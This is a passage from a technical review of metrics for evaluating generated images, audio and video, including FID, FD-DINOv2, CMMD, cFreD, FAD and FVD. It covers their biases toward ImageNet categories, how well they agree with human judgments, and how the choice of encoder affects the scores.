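| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

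Most of the 60% reduction in FID, which would look like a breakthrough if it came from a new generator, had little to do with visible quality. The faces with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest. The much smaller improvements with SwAV and CLIP leave room for a slight real gain.

Another experiment linked the effect to the categories. The researchers replaced each image's features with a list of zeros and ones marking its N most likely categories, and chose the weights to match only those lists. For faces, FID fell steeply as N increased and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 in the table. Matching N categories from the middle of the ranking had a much weaker effect. The distance based on CLIP barely changed.

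Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same features without assuming that they are Gaussian, but it has the same problem. Weights chosen to lower FID also lowered KID, by 87.5% on faces.

### FastGAN and StyleGAN2

Those weights came from a deliberate attempt to lower FID, but a generator can gain the same kind of advantage by accident. FastGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In a variant called Projected FastGAN, the discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, a network pretrained to classify ImageNet. This makes training much faster and lowers FID considerably.

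In a 2021 human preference study by Axel Sauer and colleagues, Projected FastGAN tended to produce faces of lower quality and less variety than StyleGAN2, despite its large improvements in FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared versions of the two generators with about the same FID and a similar amount of variation. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2 also scored clearly better on the Fréchet distance computed from CLIP embeddings.

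The researchers' explanation is that the discriminator is already sensitive to ImageNet categories and so pushes the generator to reproduce them, which improves FID. This fits the resampling results, but the two generators also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained discriminator. The researchers recommend checking any improvement in FID with an encoder that wasn't trained to classify ImageNet.

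### When better images get a worse FID

FID can also fail to track image quality for reasons that have little to do with Inception-v3. Stable Diffusion makes an image by removing noise in steps, and more steps generally give a better image. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) increased the number of steps from 15 to 50 and compared the results with six sets of real images. They used ImageReward, a model that scores single images, as a stand-in for human judgment of quality.

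With more steps, FID improved against two sets of face photographs but got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scene. When Lee and Pak used DINOv2 features or KID, whether the score improved or got worse still depended on the reference set. For the varied sets, FID was more closely related to how much of the variety in real images the generator covered than to how realistic each image was.

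Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examined the COCO result by splitting FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in the feature space, which add up to the total. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and one direction accounted for 24% of it. By comparing this direction with groups of images that CLIP matched to opposing descriptions, they found that it mainly ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. Two thirds of the increase in FID with more steps lay along it. (The direction with the third-largest share, 2.5%, corresponded loosely to ImageNet's food categories, among them mashed potato and burrito.)

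As the number of steps increased, Stable Diffusion's pictures became better individually but also simpler, and less like the crowded scenes in COCO. The rise in FID correctly reflected the growing difference between the two sets, but it did not mean that the individual images had become worse.

### Digits, spectrograms and medical images

Inception-v3 was trained on ordinary photographs, but developers also use FID for images that look nothing like them. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested generated images of handwritten digits and generated spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits. They embedded these images with VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and with an untrained VGG16 with random weights. They then computed density, which measures realism, and coverage, the share of real items that have a generated item nearby,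 rather than FID.

For handwritten digits, density was 0.047 with the trained network and 0.491 with the random one. For spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with the trained network and 0.653 with the random one. Naeem and colleagues considered the random network's scores more sensible, since the written digits looked good and the spoken ones included many different numbers. But a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and the random network also produced 64 numbers per image instead of 4,096. The experiment shows that ImageNet features can give implausible results on such data, but not that random features give correct ones.

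In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) found evidence against switching to an encoder trained on medical scans when evaluating generated medical images. They trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators on chest X-rays, liver CT scans, and MRI scans of the brain and heart, then computed Fréchet distances with seven encoders trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical scans.

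On chest X-rays, FID ranked four generators in the same order as three radiologists did. On liver scans, the RadImageNet encoders ranked one generator among the worst, although five specialists with medical degrees rated it best on every measure. These results support FID, but the tests were small, and each specialist saw only 20 images per generator. The human measures also sometimes disagreed. When the specialists tried to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones, the generator that the radiologists had ranked third did as well as the one they had ranked first.

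Woodland and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.475 between the specialists' ratings and a distance based on SwAV. They call it significant, although its p-value of 0.064 is above their threshold of 0.05.

Wu and colleagues tested whether generated images are useful for training, rather than whether they look realistic. Many medical researchers generate images for this purpose when their training set is small. The study used ten versions of StyleGAN3, a later generator in the same series, with FIDs on retinal photographs ranging from 176 down to 17. With each version, the researchers generated 75,921 images of eyes with signs of glaucoma, added them to the training data of two classifiers, and measured how well the classifiers detected the disease.

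FID ranked the versions mostly backwards. Its rank correlation with the classifiers' average F1 score was 0.69, where −1 would have been ideal because a lower FID should mean better images. For two diffusion models, one of which generated cross-sectional scans of the retina, the correlation was not significant. Metrics based on CLIP, DINOv2, or an encoder trained on retinal images did no better. Wu and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the generated images may have lacked variety or hard cases, or had imperfect labels.

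This is consistent with the X-ray result, since images can look realistic to a radiologist and still teach a classifier little. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes an experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals in which classifiers learned only from generated ImageNet pictures. FID didn't predict how accurately those classifiers classified real pictures.

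*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) avoids trained encoders by applying the Fréchet formula to 464 handcrafted measurements of each medical image, such as the entropy of its grey levels.

### Why FID persists

FID needs no annotators, so a developer can use it to compare hundreds of versions of a model. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) acknowledges the criticisms of FID but calls such metrics an essential, reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical. Researchers also have to compare new results with older ones, and when nobody can rerun an older model, its published FID may be the only figure available.

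FID also works well enough for many purposes. According to Borji, researchers adopted it because it agreed with human inspection and responded to slight blurring and small artefacts. It can also detect a generator that produces only a few variations within a category, which the earlier Inception Score could not. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who criticise FID, still consider it dependable for spotting failed training and tracking the progress of a run. They also write that images generally improve when a developer lowers FID by adjusting a model's settings. They base part of this assessment on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators.

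They trust FID much less for comparing different architectures or training methods, although papers commonly use it this way to claim progress. FID is also unreliable at very low scores. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, which also trains generators directly on Fréchet distances, reports that the best ImageNet generators now have a lower FID than real validation photographs, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

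## Human judgments of realism against FID, and replacement encoders

FID needs checking against human judgments if generated images can have a lower FID than real photographs and still look fake. Stein and colleagues ran the largest such check up to 2023. They tested 41 image generators by collecting more than 207,000 judgments from 1,036 paid participants.

### The real-or-fake test

Each of the 41 generators was trained on only one dataset: 13 on CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object), 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the FFHQ face photographs and 8 on the LSUN-Bedroom photographs. They included GANs, diffusion models (which turn noise into an image step by step) and several less common types.

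Each participant judged images from a single generator, mixed with photographs from that generator's training set. The images appeared one at a time, and participants labeled each one real or fake, with no time limit. They did 40 practice images and then 200 that counted. They knew that half the images were real, learned the right answer after every guess, and earned a small bonus for each correct one. At least 25 people judged each generator.

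The *human error rate* is the share of the 200 images that participants misjudged. Someone who calls 30 of the 100 generated images real and 20 of the 100 photographs fake has an error rate of 25%. A higher rate means more realistic images. If nobody could tell a generator's images from photographs, participants would be guessing, and the rate would be about 50%.

### Diffusion models against GANs

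On CIFAR10, ImageNet and bedrooms, diffusion models had significantly higher error rates than any other type of generator. On faces they did about as well as GANs, but the comparison included only one diffusion model. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet and bedrooms.

| Images | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
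| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| Bedrooms | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| Bedrooms | iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |

StyleGAN-XL had almost the same FID as DiT-XL-2 but fooled people about half as often. Its FID was also much better than ADM's, although its images looked much less real. The two projected GANs fit the pattern already described for Projected FastGAN. FID did not rank every GAN ahead of every diffusion model, though, and on CIFAR10 it agreed closely with human judgments.

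### Whether diversity explains the mismatch

FID also depends on how varied the images are, which the human error rate doesn't measure. The GANs could therefore have had low FIDs because they covered the variety of the training data better. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by computing a Vendi score, the effective number of distinct images, within each category. GigaGAN had a lower FID than several diffusion models, but greater variety can't explain this, because its Vendi scores were much further from those of real photographs than most diffusion models' were.

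Variety does explain one disagreement between FID and human judgments of realism. The researchers also ran DiT-XL-2 with much stronger guidance, a setting that pushes each image harder towards its category. The images looked more realistic, with the human error rate rising from 28.6% to 33.0%, but the effective number of distinct images per 100 fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. That change reflected a serious loss of variety, but it would look like a mistake to someone judging realism alone.

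Another possibility was that people call unusual photographs fake, which would penalise generators that produce unusual images. On ImageNet and faces, the researchers found no correlation between how rare a real photograph was and how often people called it fake. They found a small correlation on the other two datasets and attributed it to flaws in the data. Some of the "real" bedrooms, for example, were computer renderings. When the researchers removed the 6% of bedroom pictures that people most often called fake, the correlation disappeared.

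The evidence on diversity comes from one dataset, and the researchers measured diversity mainly with DINOv2, the encoder they later recommended. But the strongly guided model also scored lower on diversity within categories with most of the other encoders.

### Comparing nine encoders

Stein and colleagues then kept the Fréchet formula and replaced Inception-v3 with eight other encoders. Scores from CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE matched human judgments of realism much better than scores from Inception-v3 did. So did scores from DreamSim, a combination of encoders fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity, except on ImageNet. Scores from SwAV, an earlier candidate to replace Inception-v3, and from a small version of CLIP matched human judgments poorly.

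The researchers recommend DINOv2, and the resulting metric is usually called FD-DINOv2. It separates the two ImageNet generators that FID scored as equals, giving 79 to DiT-XL-2 and 215 to StyleGAN-XL. (Fréchet distances from different encoders are on different scales, so these numbers can't be compared with FIDs.) The strongly guided DiT-XL-2 scores 99, slightly worse than the ordinary one, so FD-DINOv2 does penalise the lost variety, but far less than FID does.

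The researchers made heatmaps with the method from the previous section to see what each encoder responded to. The supervised classifiers again responded mostly to the object they had labelled, which in bedrooms was a single item in the room. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger ImageNet collection with more categories, had much the same problem as Inception-v3, so adding categories does not seem to be enough to fix it.

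CLIP's heatmaps were brightest on a few main features, such as the eyes and lips in a face or the bed in a bedroom. The researchers presume this comes from its training on captions. MAE and data2vec learn by predicting what is in hidden parts of an image, and their heatmaps spread widely over textures and shapes, with less weight on the main object. DINOv2's heatmaps were in between, balancing main objects and overall layout.

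The researchers think DINOv2 works best because of that balance. Their explanation is plausible, but heatmaps are open to interpretation, and MAE also agreed fairly well with people although its heatmaps looked quite different. MAE also has the drawback of placing images so close together that 100 real photographs from one ImageNet category had a Vendi score of only 1.1, as if they were nearly all the same picture.

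The smallest DINOv2 encoder matched human judgments less closely than the three larger ones. Stein and colleagues chose the second-largest, which gave nearly the same results as the largest and embedded 50,000 images in about 15 minutes instead of 85. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) is one of the recent papers that report FD-DINOv2 alongside FID, citing its closer match to human judgments.

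### The same judgments three years later

Stein and colleagues released their images and human judgments, so others can test new metrics on them. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) calculated how several metrics correlate with the human error rate. The ideal correlation is −1, because a lower distance should go with a higher error rate. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

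| Metric | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96* | 0.37 | −0.11 | −0.59 |
| FD-DINOv2 | −0.98* | −0.76* | −0.94* | −0.50 |
| CMMD (CLIP embeddings) | −0.96* | −0.67* | −0.98* | −0.20 |
| CMMD's distance with DINOv2 | −0.93* | −0.46 | −0.95* | −0.79* |

FD-DINOv2 matches human judgments of realism much better than FID does on ImageNet and bedrooms, but no better on faces. For example, the face generators Efficient-vdVAE and StyleGAN2-ada both scored about 514 on FD-DINOv2, although their human error rates were 8.8% and 21.5%. Their FID scores were far apart, at 34.9 and 5.3.

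Ristori and colleagues' explanation is that encoders trained to recognise what an image shows learn to ignore small irregularities in texture and shape, which are often the signs that an image was generated. They trained a separate small classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones, then combined the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affected its decisions. The resulting score correlated significantly with human judgments on all four datasets, including −0.90 on faces. However, the correlation was weaker than FD-DINOv2's on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and they chose one part of the formula because it best matched these same human judgments.

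### CMMD

The metric in the table's third row replaces both parts of FID. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed using CLIP embeddings and a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Instead of summarising each set by its mean and covariance, MMD compares individual pairs of images with a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

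k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

With σ set to 10,

CMMD = 1000 × [average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)].

The first two averages leave out each image's comparison with itself, so the score avoids the upward bias that small samples cause in FID. If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal in expectation, and the score is about 0.

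MMD can detect differences that the Fréchet formula misses. In the previous section's example of ±1 values against a bell curve, the Fréchet distance was 0. With σ = 1, the three averages are 0.5677, 0.5774 and 0.5507, and the result before multiplying by 1000 is about 0.044. But the kernel's width has to suit the data. With σ = 10, the result would be below 0.00000001. Jayasumana and colleagues report that changing σ had little effect on the overall trends with CLIP embeddings.

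"Rethinking FID: Towards a Better Evaluation Metric for Image Generation" compared FID, KID and CMMD with human judgment using Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its output over many steps. Raters saw pairs of images made from the same prompt, one by the full model and one by a version stopped early, and chose the better-looking image. Three people judged each of 1,633 pairs. The majority favoured the full model in 92.5% of pairs and the shortened one in 6.9%. Lower scores are better on all three metrics, but the shortened model scored better on FID, with 18.42 against 21.40 for the full model, and also on KID. Only CMMD matched the raters' preference, with 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the shortened one.

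This comparison covered only two versions of one model, and FID measured how closely the images resembled COCO photographs, which the raters didn't judge. The extra steps may therefore have raised FID for the reason Lee and Kim found with Stable Diffusion.

FID is harder to defend in another of their experiments. The researchers converted Muse's images into grids of discrete codes, replaced each code with a random one 20% of the time, and turned the grids back into images. The damage was obvious, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD got worse, from 0.721 to 1.190. When they damaged real COCO photographs the same way and compared them with the originals, FID even fell over the first few levels of damage.

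CMMD also gave stable readings from small sets of images, where FID needed more than 20,000, and computing its distance for 30,000 images took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 for FID. But CMMD changes both the encoder and the distance, so it is unclear which change explains its successes. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked generators almost identically when they used the same encoder, which suggests that the encoder matters more. The distance still made some difference in the table above, where, with DINOv2 embeddings, MMD did better than the Fréchet distance on faces and worse on ImageNet.

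### Including the prompt with cFreD

None of these metrics checks whether an image matches its prompt. If a generator draws a perfect cat whenever the prompt asks for a dog, and a perfect dog whenever it asks for a cat, the set as a whole still looks right. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, use this example to motivate cFreD, which compares real and generated images prompt by prompt:

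cFreD = average over prompts x of [‖μ₁(x) − μ₂(x)‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)].

Here μ₁(x) and μ₂(x) are the expected embeddings of a real and a generated image for prompt x, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the variation that remains once the prompt is known. Suppose each image is represented by one number, −1 for a dog and +1 for a cat. Half the prompts ask for each animal, and the generator always draws the other one. The real and generated sets both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But for each prompt, the real and generated values differ by 2 and have no remaining variation, so cFreD is 2² = 4.

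Koo and colleagues compared metrics with human preferences in three tests. The table shows how often each metric ranked a pair of models the same way people did. Chance would give 50%.

| Test | Models | cFreD | FID | FD-DINOv2 | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 9, plus real photographs | 91.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| PartiPrompts | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| COCO prompts | 9 more recent models | 66.7% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 30.6% |

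They also give cFreD correlations of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.33 in the three tests. These are squared values, so the last one corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about −0.57. Squaring hides the direction of the relationship. On the COCO prompts, FD-DINOv2 has a squared correlation of 0.29, but people tended to prefer the models that scored worse on it. Of the nine models, people liked FLUX.1 [dev] best and Stable Diffusion 1.5 least, but these came seventh and third on FD-DINOv2.

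This is a serious warning about using any of these metrics on recent models, but the test had weaknesses. It used only 1,000 prompts, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably, and the human ranking came from a public leaderboard, not from votes on these images. Voters there also chose the image they preferred, which may not be the one most like a COCO photograph. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) notes more generally that a distance between fixed features measures how much an image changed, not whether it got worse. For example, a polished picture and a clumsy one can be equally far from an ordinary snapshot.

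To choose encoders for cFreD, Koo and colleagues tried every combination of 43 image encoders and 43 text encoders, 1,849 in all, on the PartiPrompts test. The choice made little difference. Vision transformers trained on about 10 million images averaged 0.78, and those trained on about 10 billion averaged 0.79. The input size used by Inception-v3 gave 0.76, and the one used by DINOv2 gave 0.74, but a resolution of 1,024 pixels did worst, at 0.56.

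This test ranks only four models, too few to separate good encoders from adequate ones. The researchers also had no suitable real photographs, so for each prompt they used the generated image that people liked best as the reference. Models whose images people preferred therefore supplied more of the references, which lowers their distances whichever encoder is used. On the COCO prompts, rankings from DINOv2 agreed with the human ranking more often than those from Inception-v3, though Inception-v3 was still a reasonable baseline.

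Models trained on human preferences did better there. HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which image people will choose, ordered 80.6% of the pairs correctly. Koo and colleagues argue that such models may go out of date as generators and tastes change, whereas cFreD needs no preference data.

### FID on one face generator

FID seems to match human judgments much better when a developer uses it to follow a single generator during training. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, trained a GAN on face photographs and saved it at 24 points as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants judged 720 of its faces and 720 photographs as real or fake, seeing each for about a third of a second. As FID fell, people called more of the generated faces real and took longer to recognise the fakes. On average, they called the best generated faces real more often than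 the photographs.

The exceptions involved small areas of the image. Some faces from versions with a low FID had badly formed glasses or unnatural skin, and people readily called them fake. People accepted other faces that came from versions with a high FID but had convincing glasses. The faces that scored well on both measures had no glasses.

Part of this disagreement is unavoidable because FID describes a whole set of images, which can contain both good and bad ones. Nierula and colleagues identified the problems with glasses and skin by looking through examples, and did not measure how much each contributed to FID. The participants also often disagreed with one another, especially about the better faces. Still, the pattern fits Inception-v3's weak response to faces.

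The study tested one generator. FID successfully ordered that generator's training stages, but this is little evidence of how well it compares GANs with diffusion models, a task for which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also trust FID much less.

### What a realism test leaves out

A generator that stored its training photographs and returned them at random would have a human error rate of about 50%, the best possible, and an excellent FID. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples of real ImageNet training images with the full set of 1.2 million. A sample of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13, and one of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85, which is lower than almost any generator achieves.

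Stein and colleagues therefore looked for copies by comparing the pixels of each generated image with those of the training images. Most of the CIFAR10 generators had reproduced some training images exactly. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copies on the other datasets. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images were close reconstructions of a training photograph, so copying does not explain its good FD-DINOv2 score on ImageNet. None of the automatic memorization metrics the researchers tested was reliable, and two gave nearly the same readings when the researchers substituted test images that the generators had never seen.

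To account for variety, Vashist and colleagues suggest reporting two average distances. The distance from each generated image to the nearest real one measures realism, and the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one measures coverage. With DINOv2 embeddings and distances multiplied by 100, DiT-XL-2 scored 58.0 for realism and 53.9 for coverage, while StyleGAN-XL scored 76.2 and 62.6. StyleGAN-XL was worse on both, which supports the conclusion that variety wasn't the reason for its low FID.

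Realism is a sensible standard for pictures that people will look at but a poor one for images meant to train a classifier, as the glaucoma experiment in the previous section showed. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work. They also leave open whether FD-DINOv2 works for medical or astronomical images.

### Where DINOv2 falls short

Some evidence suggests that FD-DINOv2 doesn't transfer well to unusual images. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) found that it only partly corrected FID's bias towards familiar kinds of picture, and still ranked generators of agricultural images inconsistently. The cause is hard to investigate because the 142 million images used to train DINOv2 are not public. The paper proposes a rival metric with no trained encoder, which was a reason to look for such failures, but the difficulty with faces also suggests poor transfer.

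Replacing the encoder also doesn't fix the problems with the Fréchet formula. In tests by Vashist and colleagues, FD-DINOv2 ranked a fast generator called Priming-L above DiT-XL-2, although DiT-XL-2 scored slightly better on measures of both realism and coverage. All three measurements used DINOv2, so the disagreement comes from how they summarise the embeddings. The disagreement doesn't show which ranking people would agree with.

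FD-DINOv2 is also a less independent measure when the generator itself uses DINOv2. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested a new sampling method in nine settings. The method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features, and the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator.

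Using several encoders reduces dependence on any one of them. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* does this with FDr6, an average over six encoders, including Inception-v3 and DINOv2, but warns against treating the result as a replacement for human evaluation.

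## Fréchet distances for generated sound and video

The Fréchet distance behind FID needs only two sets of embeddings, so developers can apply it to sound or video by changing the encoder. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) both date from 2018. Researchers test them by damaging real recordings in controlled ways, such as adding noise or shuffling the order of events, and checking whether the distance rises.

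### The usual encoders

*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) introduced FAD to evaluate software that cleans up music recordings. Its encoder, VGGish, is a sound classifier trained to sort YouTube videos into more than 3,000 categories. A program cuts the recordings into overlapping one-second windows, turns each window into 128 numbers, and compares the windows with those from a large set of clean music. The order of the windows doesn't affect the result. FAD correlated at 0.52 with listeners' judgments of distorted music, compared with 0.39 for a standard measure that needs the clean original.

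Developers now use several other encoders. *Video Object Segmentation-Aware Audio Generation* (2025) reports distances from VGGish and two other classifiers, PANNs and PaSST. A distance's name doesn't always identify its encoder. *AudioX-Turbo* (2026) calls the VGGish version FAD and the PANNs version FD, while *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) uses FAD for a distance based on CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound and text. The choice of encoder can change which systems score best. *ETTA* (2024) notes that a distance based on the encoder OpenL3 can measure stereo sound, and that stereo generators did noticeably better on it than earlier mono ones.

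*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) bases FVD on I3D, a network trained to recognise 400 human actions in YouTube clips, and uses the network's final scores for those actions as the embedding. Among models with a wide range of FVDs, FVD agreed with human raters about which of two models was better 71.9% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 83.3% of the time. When two models' FVDs were less than 50 points apart, FVD's agreement with the raters was close to chance. Developers still report FVD, for example for the simulated driving videos in *ReactDrive* (2026).

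### Six audio encoders and four kinds of change

The most systematic test of audio encoders is by Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*. Jeong took 2,620 recordings of speech and 2,000 environmental sounds, altered every clip in one way at a time, and computed the FAD between the originals and the altered copies. The changes fall along three axes, the last of which has two parts:

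- *Recall* is tolerance of harmless variation. The changes were pitch shifts of one or two semitones and playback about 10% faster or slower. A large response here is a false difference.
- *Precision* is sensitivity to poor sound quality. The changes were white noise, the removal of high frequencies, and reverberation.
- *Alignment* is sensitivity to changes that would make a sound stop matching its prompt. Its semantic part covers the identity of the source, which Jeong altered with pitch shifts of four or eight semitones and with changes to the resonances. Its structural part covers the order of events, which Jeong altered by reversing clips or by cutting them into chunks of 0.1 to 1 second and shuffling the chunks.

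The raw distances were on very different scales. Under white noise, the FAD from EnCodec reached 148.8, while the FAD from CLAP barely reached 1. Jeong therefore rescaled them:

S = ln(1 + FAD) / ln(1 + FADmax),

where FADmax is the largest FAD that the encoder gave for any change. S is 0 if the encoder doesn't respond at all and 1 for the change it responds to most. The table gives averages of S, except in the recall column, which gives 1 minus the average, so that a higher number means more tolerance.

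| Encoder | Trained to | Recall | Precision | Source identity | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in hidden parts of a sound | 0.645 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compress audio | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.254 | 0.042 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | Learn from unlabelled speech | 0.767 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.170 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.140 |
| CLAP | Match sounds with text | 0.694 | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.238 |
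| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.889 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.495 |

Whisper responded strongly to shuffled or reversed sound but had the weakest response to noise and to changes in pitch and timbre. That fits its training, since a transcript depends on the order of the sounds but should be the same whether the speaker's voice is high or low and whether or not the room is noisy.

VGGish had nearly the opposite profile. It responded most to changes in the source and only weakly to changes in order, presumably because a classifier can recognise a barking dog wherever the bark occurs in the clip. It was also the most sensitive to harmless variation. Raising the pitch by one semitone gave a score of 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper. A developer who tuned a generator to lower its VGGish distance might therefore make its sounds less varied than listeners would like.

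EnCodec barely responded to order. Like four of the other encoders, it produces a series of embeddings for each clip, which Jeong averaged into one. An average ignores order, so 1, 5, 3 and 5, 3, 1 both give 3. Shuffling can change the average only if the embeddings also depend on the surrounding sound, as Whisper's seem to.

### Choosing an audio encoder

These results support using AudioMAE, or EnCodec, to detect noise and other faults in sound quality, and Whisper to check whether events happen in the right order. VGGish is suitable for checking what made a sound if some false differences are acceptable. Jeong advises developers to choose an encoder that fits their goal and to name the encoder when they report a score.

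VGGish, AudioMAE, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper all take audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so none of them can detect a fault confined to higher frequencies. Most people can hear well above that limit.

The rescaling gives higher scores to encoders with large raw distances, so comparisons between encoders in the table need some care. A change that produces a tenth of an encoder's FADmax scores 0.55 if the FADmax is 149, but only 0.14 if it is 1. EnCodec's low score for order is still convincing, because the rescaling would have raised it.

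Jeong also reports a correlation of −0.67 between sensitivity to source and sensitivity to order across the six encoders, but it falls to about −0.03 without Whisper, so it is little evidence that encoders must trade one for the other. Most training tasks have only one encoder in the study, and the encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so the results are better evidence about these six encoders than about training tasks in general. The study included no listeners and no music.

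### Comparisons with listeners

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, ran similar tests on music and then checked the metrics against listeners' judgments. They added noise, altered notes and their timing, generated music with a shorter memory of what came before, and reduced the variety of prompts. Across 11 levels of each kind of damage, the average rank correlation between the standard FAD and the true order was 0.49. VGGish was especially poor at detecting wrong notes and timing, even when the researchers replaced the Fréchet formula with better distances.

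An alternative, the MAUVE Audio Divergence, uses MERT, an encoder trained on unlabelled music. The metric groups the embeddings of real and generated music into clusters and compares how much of each set falls in each cluster. Its average rank correlation was 0.84.

The researchers then collected preferences on 2,520 pairs of clips from seven music generators. FAD ordered 12 of the 21 pairs of generators as listeners did, barely better than guessing. It also matched listeners on 12 pairs with CLAP as its encoder, while MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) matched them on 17. Huang and colleagues call MAD's result statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07. MAD also ranked Stable Audio Open first, although listeners ranked it fifth. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied several metrics, including MAD, to five music generators in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* and got inconsistent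 results.

*Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (2024) found that for environmental sounds, too, how well the Fréchet distance agrees with listeners depends on the encoder. According to *SsgCaps* (2026), PANNs gives a better match than VGGish.

The formula can also hide faults that the encoder detects. If a generator puts the same click in 5% of its clips, a mean and covariance computed over all clips will dilute the effect. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (Jeong, 2026) replaced the Gaussian summary with a method that matches individual clips. After adjustment for scale, this method responded 1.9 to 3.6 times as strongly as FAD to such repeated faults, depending on the encoder.

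The full metric also corrects the embeddings with a small trained network, and it matched listeners' ratings of audio quality better than FAD did. Correcting the embeddings usually mattered most for five of the eight encoders tested, and changing the distance alone mattered most for none. This suggests the encoder matters more than the formula, as Stein and colleagues found for images. However, Jeong trained the correction on the same four kinds of change used in that comparison, which probably favoured the correction.

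### Damaging motion without making the frames worse

Video adds a difficulty, because most ways of damaging motion also damage the individual frames. To separate these effects, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, made two distorted copies of each real video. In one, they warped or blurred every frame in the same way. In the other, they chose a new warp or blur at random for each frame, so the picture flickered or wobbled. The individual frames were about equally bad in both copies, but only the second had badly damaged motion.

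Ge and colleagues computed FID on the frames to check that they matched, and the two copies' scores differed by at most 1.1% on each of six datasets. When the distortion changed from frame to frame, FVD rose by 14% to 18% on four of the datasets, by 35.7% on time-lapse videos of the sky, and by only 3.6% on videos of faces.

There is no agreed amount by which FVD should rise, so these percentages alone don't prove that it responds too little. A reversed ranking is stronger evidence. In one example, the researchers made the warping slightly milder but let it vary between frames. The result wobbled severely, yet its FVD was 310.52, a better (lower) score than the 317.10 for the version with steady warping.

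Unterthiner and colleagues found that FVD could detect temporal distortions, but they tested it by swapping frames or splicing different videos together. Generators rarely make such mistakes, so flicker is a more realistic test.

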